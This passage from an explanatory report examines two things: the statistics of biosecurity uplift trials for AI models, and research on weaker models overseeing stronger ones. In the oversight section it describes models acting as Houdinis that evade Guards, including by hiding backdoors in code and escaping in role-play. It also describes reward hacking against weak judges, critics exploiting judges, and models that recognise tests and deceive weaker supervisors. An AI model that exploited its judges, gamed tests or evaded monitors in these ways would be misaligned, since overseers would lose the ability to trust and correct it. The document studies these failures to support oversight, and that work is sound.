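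The trial's reassuring result may not hold for newer models, since Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more broadly that people in biosecurity rely too much on lack of laboratory experience as a barrier, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. The trial gives this argument some support, since over half of the control group learned to grow cells without AI. However, about 93% of that group failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, which gives some support to the view that inexperience is a barrier.

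The scoring also made the laboratory trial less sensitive. A participant had to complete all three core tasks to count as a success, so an improvement in growing cells could not raise the success rate if the same people then got stuck on another core task. Graded plans and question sets, by contrast, give credit for partial progress.

### The gap between two models

For two AI systems A and B, the gap in uplift is the difference between their uplifts. If both share a control group, the control result cancels:

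(p_A − p₀) − (p_B − p₀) = p_A − p_B

A trial that only needs to measure this gap can therefore leave out the control group and give half the participants one model and half the other. The number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the trial's power, its chance of detecting the gap if it exists, at 80%. For success rates of 30% and 40%, n is 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 people in each group.

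| Success with model B | Success with model A | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 90 |
| 30% | 40% | 353 |
| 30% | 35% | 1,372 |
| 5% | 10% | 431 |
| 1% | 3% | 764 |

Halving the gap a trial needs to detect roughly quadruples the number of participants required. A trial the size of Active Site's, with 76 people in each group, could reliably detect only gaps of about 22 percentage points or more when the weaker model's users succeed 30% of the time. According to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the trial, it cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At the same cost per person, a trial with two groups of 353 would cost $8.8 million. The actual total would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

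Comparing uplifts from separate trials requires even more participants, because each trial's control group adds its own random error. If 20% of each control group succeeded, detecting the same ten-point gap would take about 604 people in each of the four groups, or about 2,400 in all.

Hong and colleagues expected much larger effects than they found. They planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per group would have given 90% power to detect that difference. At the low success rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, an effect many people would consider worrying.

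A larger trial with the same design could not have shown how two models differ in uplift either. Participants in the Active Site trial could switch between models from three companies, and those in Zhang and colleagues' study could also choose from several. This is realistic, because an attacker can do the same, but it means nobody can attribute the uplift to one model.

Trials that grade plans need fewer people because each plan gets a score instead of a pass or a fail. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 63 people in each group are enough to detect a ten-point gap. Anthropic's groups were much smaller. The 21-point gap between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is probably real if the stated margins are 95% intervals, but it could easily be chance if they are standard errors. Anthropic released the two models on the same day, so the result compares a larger model with a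 smaller one and doesn't measure progress over time.

The best available comparison of models released months apart comes from the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training 16 hours each to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

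| Model | Release | People | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 12 | 4.3 |

Users of Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than users of the older Opus 4.5. The newer model is unlikely to have been less helpful. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the other groups had three, and with ten people in each group, one or two weak participants can move an average by this much. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview's users did significantly better than a control group of six people without AI, but says only that they did better "on average" than users of Opus 4.6.

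If individual failure counts had a standard deviation of about 2.5, the difference of 2.3 failures between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 would just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The trial may therefore have detected a jump between models two months apart, but it could not have measured its size precisely. Mythos Preview also fell well short of Anthropic's own bar for notable capability, an average of fewer than 1.8 failures.

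### Results that come after the next model

METR counted four frontier models that came out while the laboratory trial was running. Hong and colleagues added two of them, GPT-5 on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The trial ended on 22 August, so participants had access to GPT-5 for about two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for five days. The results therefore mostly reflect older models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.

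The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 and Anthropic had released Opus 4.5. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. It also decided that the model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with models of that generation.

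Short written trials fit into the weeks between training and release, but long laboratory trials take more time, so METR proposes running the long ones about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests can be trusted. METR notes that this works only if the developer can reverse a release. An open-weight release can't be reversed, so the developer has to run the relevant trial beforehand or allow for what the trial might show.

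### What question sets predict

Benchmarks are quick to run on each new model but can be expensive to create. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. A good benchmark score also may not translate into help for a user. In early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but novices with access to o3 and similar models then did no better than the control group on the main outcome of the laboratory trial.

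Experts expected a larger effect. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the result. The median forecast was a success rate of 12% without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. Expert judgement is therefore a poor replacement for a trial, at least before experts have seen the results of one.

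A benchmark could overestimate how much every model helps and still rank the models correctly. Anthropic's Claude 4 results allow a small test of this, because Anthropic ran question sets and a planning trial on the same three models.

| Measure | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative uplift in the planning trial | 1.53× | 1.70× | 2.53× |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
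| Unusual biology questions | 41% | 37% | 45% |

The first question set showed no gap between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, although their users' plans scored 21 points apart. Sonnet 4 scored below Sonnet 3.7 on both the second question set and the Virology Capabilities Test, the reverse of their order in the trial. On longer virology tasks, which the models carried out alone with software tools, all three ranked in the same order as in the trial. This is mildly encouraging for long tasks, but a random ordering of three models would match the trial one time in six.

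The results in the later system card are also mixed. In the trial with biologists, people using Mythos Preview made about a third fewer critical errors than those using Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test, with 57% compared to 48%. But it led by only two and three points on the two long virology tasks, and both models were close to the maximum on one of them. A developer who looked only at the long tasks would have seen almost no progress.

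A trial that grades people's written plans is a better substitute than a question set because it includes a human user, but it is still a written task. Anthropic calls such trials weaker proxies for the real world, where people also need materials, practical skill and persistence. Nobody has run a planning trial and a laboratory trial with the same models and similar participants, so there is no good estimate of how much a higher plan score raises laboratory success.

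### Users' skill and the choice of control group

A trial measures how well a model and its users perform together. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with AI often scored lower than the models did alone. On one set of molecular biology questions, they scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%. But on Humanity's Last Exam they scored 28% and the best model scored 21%, so users can sometimes improve on the model's performance.

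All participants in the laboratory trial had received four hours of training in using AI. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, although they could have used the models to get feedback on photographs of their work. Participants who used the models more were not noticeably more successful at growing cells, so more use alone may not help much.

A trial can also miss a gap between two models if participants use them poorly. Suppose skilled users would succeed 30% of the time with one model and 40% with the other, but ordinary users would succeed 30% and 35% of the time. Detecting the gap would take 1,372 ordinary users in each group, compared with 353 skilled users. A finding of "no difference" among ordinary users might not hold for an attacker who has practised for months.

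Most trials give the control group the internet without AI. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) defends this baseline as the most easily accessible alternative. It is stable and shows how much AI as a whole has added. But it is becoming artificial, since researchers now have to block the AI summaries in ordinary search results to create it. It also doesn't measure a new model's marginal risk when good open-weight models are already available. If people score 25% with the internet, 55% with an existing open-weight model and 60% with a new one, the new model's uplift is 35 points over the internet but only five over the existing model. For a decision about releasing the new model's weights, the group using the existing model is the more informative control.

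A result for novices doesn't necessarily apply to experts. Experts start from a higher level, which leaves less room for relative uplift, but they can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. Novices far outnumber experts and have more to learn. Biology specialists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic reported that it helped most in the areas they knew least, although one said they might just have missed more of its errors there.

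Trials with experts are also harder to run because, as METR notes, expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when the task is new research. The lack of evidence about experts is a serious gap because a trained group that already succeeds some of the time may need only a little help to become dangerous, and a trial with 10 or 12 people per model could easily miss such a small effect.

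## Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Developers typically have one frontier AI agent review another's actions, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), but they may prefer an older, weaker model that they understand better and trust more. Older models may also help train newer ones. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI development could naturally proceed with each generation of models judging the next during training.

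The relevant capability gap is between the overseer and the model it oversees, on the task of checking. A lag between companies or countries doesn't measure this, since both models may come from the same company. The time between the models' releases is also a poor measure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 about three months apart, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that Opus 4.6 solved 60.5% of a set of abstract puzzles and Opus 4.5 only 28.8%. These scores measure how well each model solves puzzles, whereas an overseer has to judge another model's solution.

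### Separate ratings for the overseer and the overseen

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this gap by having language models play four games against each other. In each game, a Guard tries to maintain oversight and a Houdini tries to defeat it. Each model gets a separate rating for each role, because a model that deceives well may not be equally good at detecting deception.

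The ratings follow the Elo formula from chess. If the Guard's rating is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The Guard has a 50% chance when the ratings are equal. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the Guard's chance is 1/11, or about 9%. The chance is 24% at a 200-point gap and 1% at an 800-point gap.

Engels and colleagues then plotted both ratings against general capability, measured by Arena ratings, which are based on users' votes. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat while the model is too weak to play properly, then rise in a straight line, then level off once it plays perfectly. The slope of the line is the number of points a model gains in the game for each point of general capability.

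| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of higher general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy through discussion and votes | Both ratings rise, the Guard's faster |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct answer after two models argue | The Guard's rating rises, the Houdini's stays flat |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden fault | Both ratings rise, the Houdini's faster |
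| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping in a role-played story | The Guard's rating rises, the Houdini's stays mostly flat |

A developer's trusted models improve too, so a constant gap in general capability can become safer or more dangerous over time, depending on the slopes. Suppose the overseer always stays 200 general points behind, and each general point adds one game point for a Guard and half a game point for a Houdini. Every time both models gain 100 general points, the overseer's position improves by 50 game points. If the slopes are swapped, it worsens by 50.

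Backdoor Code is the most worrying of the four games, but its Houdini slope is steep because more capable models more often managed to produce a program with a working hidden fault. Their working faults were no more likely to escape the Guard than those written by less capable models. The faults were also simple, and often obvious to a person, so the game is weak evidence about how well an overseer would do with a large, realistic program.

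### Success rates at a 400-point gap

From the fitted lines, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general capability.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge in Debate is barely more accurate than chance. Debate still looks much safer than the other games because a judge who guesses between two answers is right half the time.

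These estimates, especially the one for Wargames, are easy to confuse with the 9% from the Elo formula. The 9% applies when the two players' ratings in the game itself differ by 400 points, whereas the estimates in the table start from a 400-point difference in Arena ratings, which corresponds to a different rating gap in each game. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. No opponent is involved, so the lead doesn't give a weaker model's chance of catching the stronger model's mistakes.

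The estimates are also extrapolations, since the models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 on Arena and no two were 400 points apart. The researchers had to instruct the models to act as adversaries, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently. A developer shouldn't approve or reject an overseer based on these percentages, but it could use the same method to rate its own two models on the checking task it cares about.

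### Chains of overseers

The estimates allow for intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a model stronger still. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Each step is easier than having the trusted model oversee the strongest one directly, but every step has to succeed.

Whether this helps depends on which side the task favours. The example below covers a total general gap of 400 points and assumes that each general point adds one game point in either role. In the first case, every model's Guard rating is 400 points higher than its Houdini rating, and in the second, the two ratings are equal.

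| Number of steps | Success if the task favours the Guard | Success if it favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% (76% per step) | 6% (24% per step) |
| 3 | 56% (82% per step) | 3% (32% per step) |

Adding one intermediate model raises the chance of success in the first case and lowers it in the second. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but a flaw that the first overseer misses could make every later overseer less reliable.

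### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

An overseer can also influence a stronger model by supplying its training data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) tested whether a strong model trained on a weak model's labels would copy the weak model's mistakes or outperform it. The weak model stood in for people supervising AI systems much more capable than themselves.

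They first trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They trained a large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best the student could have done. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

where each term is a score on the task, and the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. If the weak model scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that scores 60% has learned nothing beyond its supervisor's level, and its PGR is zero.

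The same PGR can leave students very different distances below the ceiling. If the weak model scores 85%, the student 87.5% and the ceiling is 90%, PGR is still 50%. The shortfall is 2.5 points, compared with 15 in the first example. As the gap between the two models widens, PGR must rise to keep the shortfall constant.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. Burns and colleagues think this is possible because the strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge from earlier training, so the labels only need to bring it out. They got better results by also rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own answers, even when it disagreed with the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

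The results were much worse for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a standard step in training assistants. PGR on this task was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the gap between the models was fairly small.

The effect of a larger gap varied by task. On language tasks, stronger students recovered a larger share of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the gap was small. Training through two intermediate models helped in chess, but it helped little on language tasks and not at all in predicting preferences. When the gap was large, students often improved early in training and then got worse as they started to learn the supervisor's mistakes.

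Later work mostly suggests that results get worse as the gap grows. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that PGR fell steadily in image recognition as the supervisor became weaker relative to the student. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a student with 7 billion parameters improved more with a supervisor of the same size than with one that had 1.5 billion parameters.

More labels don't necessarily solve the problem. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's performance and concludes that the supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, and that the student must not train on the supervisor's labels for too long. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) concludes that an intermediate number of weak labels works best, and that too many can eliminate the student's advantage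 over its supervisor.

PGR is hard to use for oversight decisions because its ceiling requires correct labels, which nobody has for the tasks where people most need help. Burns and colleagues also warn that their strong models had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks. Abilities that no person has demonstrated may be harder to bring out.

### Help from critics and debates

A weak overseer can get help from a strong model. In a debate, two models argue and the overseer judges. In a critique, one model looks for faults in another's answer, and the overseer considers the answer and the critique. If the critic is as strong as the model it criticises, the overseer only has to assess an objection, which may be easier than finding it.

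Elasky and colleagues tested this on programming problems and abstract puzzles, comparing debate with a baseline in which the judge saw only the answer and its author's defence of it. The gain below is in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that weights recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones equally.

| Stronger model and judge | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Score gap | Gain from debate |
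|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 points | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 points | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 points | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 points | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 points | +14.0 |

The last two pairs had almost the same score gap on the same programming problems, but debate clearly helped only one of them. That pair's gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, still much more than the other pair's. The score gap therefore doesn't predict whether a critic will help.

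A better predictor of whether a judge benefited was whether the critic could tell correct answers from wrong ones more reliably than the judge could alone. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic had no meaningful advantage. Those judges also relied too much on the critiques. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the answer itself 67 to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31% with one.

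Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added almost nothing. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. But a developer can easily run the test that Elasky and colleagues propose, by giving the critic and the judge the same answers and comparing how many each classifies correctly.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with a smaller, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge that decided its reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Its accuracy held up for much longer with a critic.

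Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when correct answers determined the reward. The critic recovered about 45% of the gap, but the baseline here is training with a weak judge, whereas Burns and colleagues' PGR uses the weak model's own score. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but an extra round of debate brought accuracy almost back to the level with the stronger judge. Rebuttals may therefore help in training, even though they added little in Elasky and colleagues' one-off judgements.

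The critic can exploit the judge as well. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of critiques to prevent this, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They expect persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to detect in subjects that lack the clear answers of mathematics.

The benefits of debate also depend on who is judging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about unfamiliar science and technology. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. This is a substantial correction, since about half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two statements.

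AI judges had mixed results. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models started out much more accurate than the human judges, so they had less room to improve. The results don't rule out useful AI judges, but a developer can't assume that a method that helps people will also help a weaker model.

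A weak model may also be useful as the critic. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) trains a strong model using a weaker model's comments. The comments only have to prompt the strong model to make better use of its existing knowledge without misleading it. They don't have to include the right answer or a final verdict.

### Checking and producing

The main argument for tolerating a large general gap is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can be extremely hard, but anyone with a computer can check proposed factors by multiplying them. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search, because a producer has to find a good answer among a vast number of possibilities while a checker has to assess only one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares checking to picking a name from a list instead of recalling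 it.

There is some evidence that AI models are better at judging answers than at producing them. In Elasky and colleagues' tests, the stronger models solved 60 to 74% of the programming problems but judged 76 to 91% of proposed answers correctly. Part of the difference is due to guessing, since a yes-or-no verdict can be right by luck but a guessed program almost never works.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets out conditions under which a person could safely accept a claim from a stronger model. The person relies only on checks that each have a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most 20% per check, a false claim passes all five of five checks at most about 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). The limit for each check has to hold whatever happened earlier in the conversation, because the model's answers can influence which questions the person asks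 next.

Few real tasks have checks this good. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that only formal domains, such as mathematical proofs, running programs and games, have accurate checkers that need few resources and withstand a model trained to satisfy them. It simulates an imperfect judge choosing the best of 4,096 answers. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, its choice brings only half the improvement that a perfect judge's would. This is a mild case because no model has been trained to raise the judge's scores. Kenton and colleagues found that with such training, quality can fall while scores keep rising.

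An overseer also needs to know what to look for. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) points out that a model may be good at judging individual answers but bad at writing a complete answer key or set of tests. If the overseer leaves an important case out of its tests, it will approve faulty work no matter how accurately it applies the rest.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how checking is affected by the abilities of the model that checks an answer and the model that wrote it, using 15 models and more than 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Stronger models' errors were harder to detect, so an overseer that stays the same will tend to miss a larger share of errors as the model it oversees improves.

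The overseer's problem-solving ability mattered most on problems of medium difficulty. Extra ability helped little on easy problems, and on hard ones it helped only above a threshold. In some cases GPT-4o was no more useful as a checker than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much. A large gap in general ability can therefore be acceptable for work that has reliable tests or is easy to check, but it is risky for a research plan or a long program whose faults neither model's tests would reveal.

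### Small gaps that can defeat oversight

Even a small gap in general capability may be too large if the stronger model is much better at deception or at recognising tests. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) cites earlier research in which strong models deceived weaker supervisors more as the capability gap grew. Engels and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because general capability helped the Guard more than the Houdini in three of their four games. But the models they tested are now old and were playing roles in simplified games.

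A separate problem is that the model being overseen may recognise tests, which can make the overseer's results look better than they are. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never in a test that it recognises. The developer will measure a rate of 0.5% if the model recognises half of the tests, and 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate, if it recognises 90%. The measured rate can fall in this way without any change in either model's general capability.

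Small differences in reliability also matter over many rounds when a single failure could be disastrous. Engels and colleagues' estimate of how long oversight lasts uses the same arithmetic as time horizons. A failure becomes more likely than not after about 69 rounds at 99% reliability and 34 at 98%, so a capability gap that lowers the overseer's reliability from 99% to 98% halves that time.

An overseer that passes its tests today may also do worse at overseeing the next model. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, some faster than the institute had expected.
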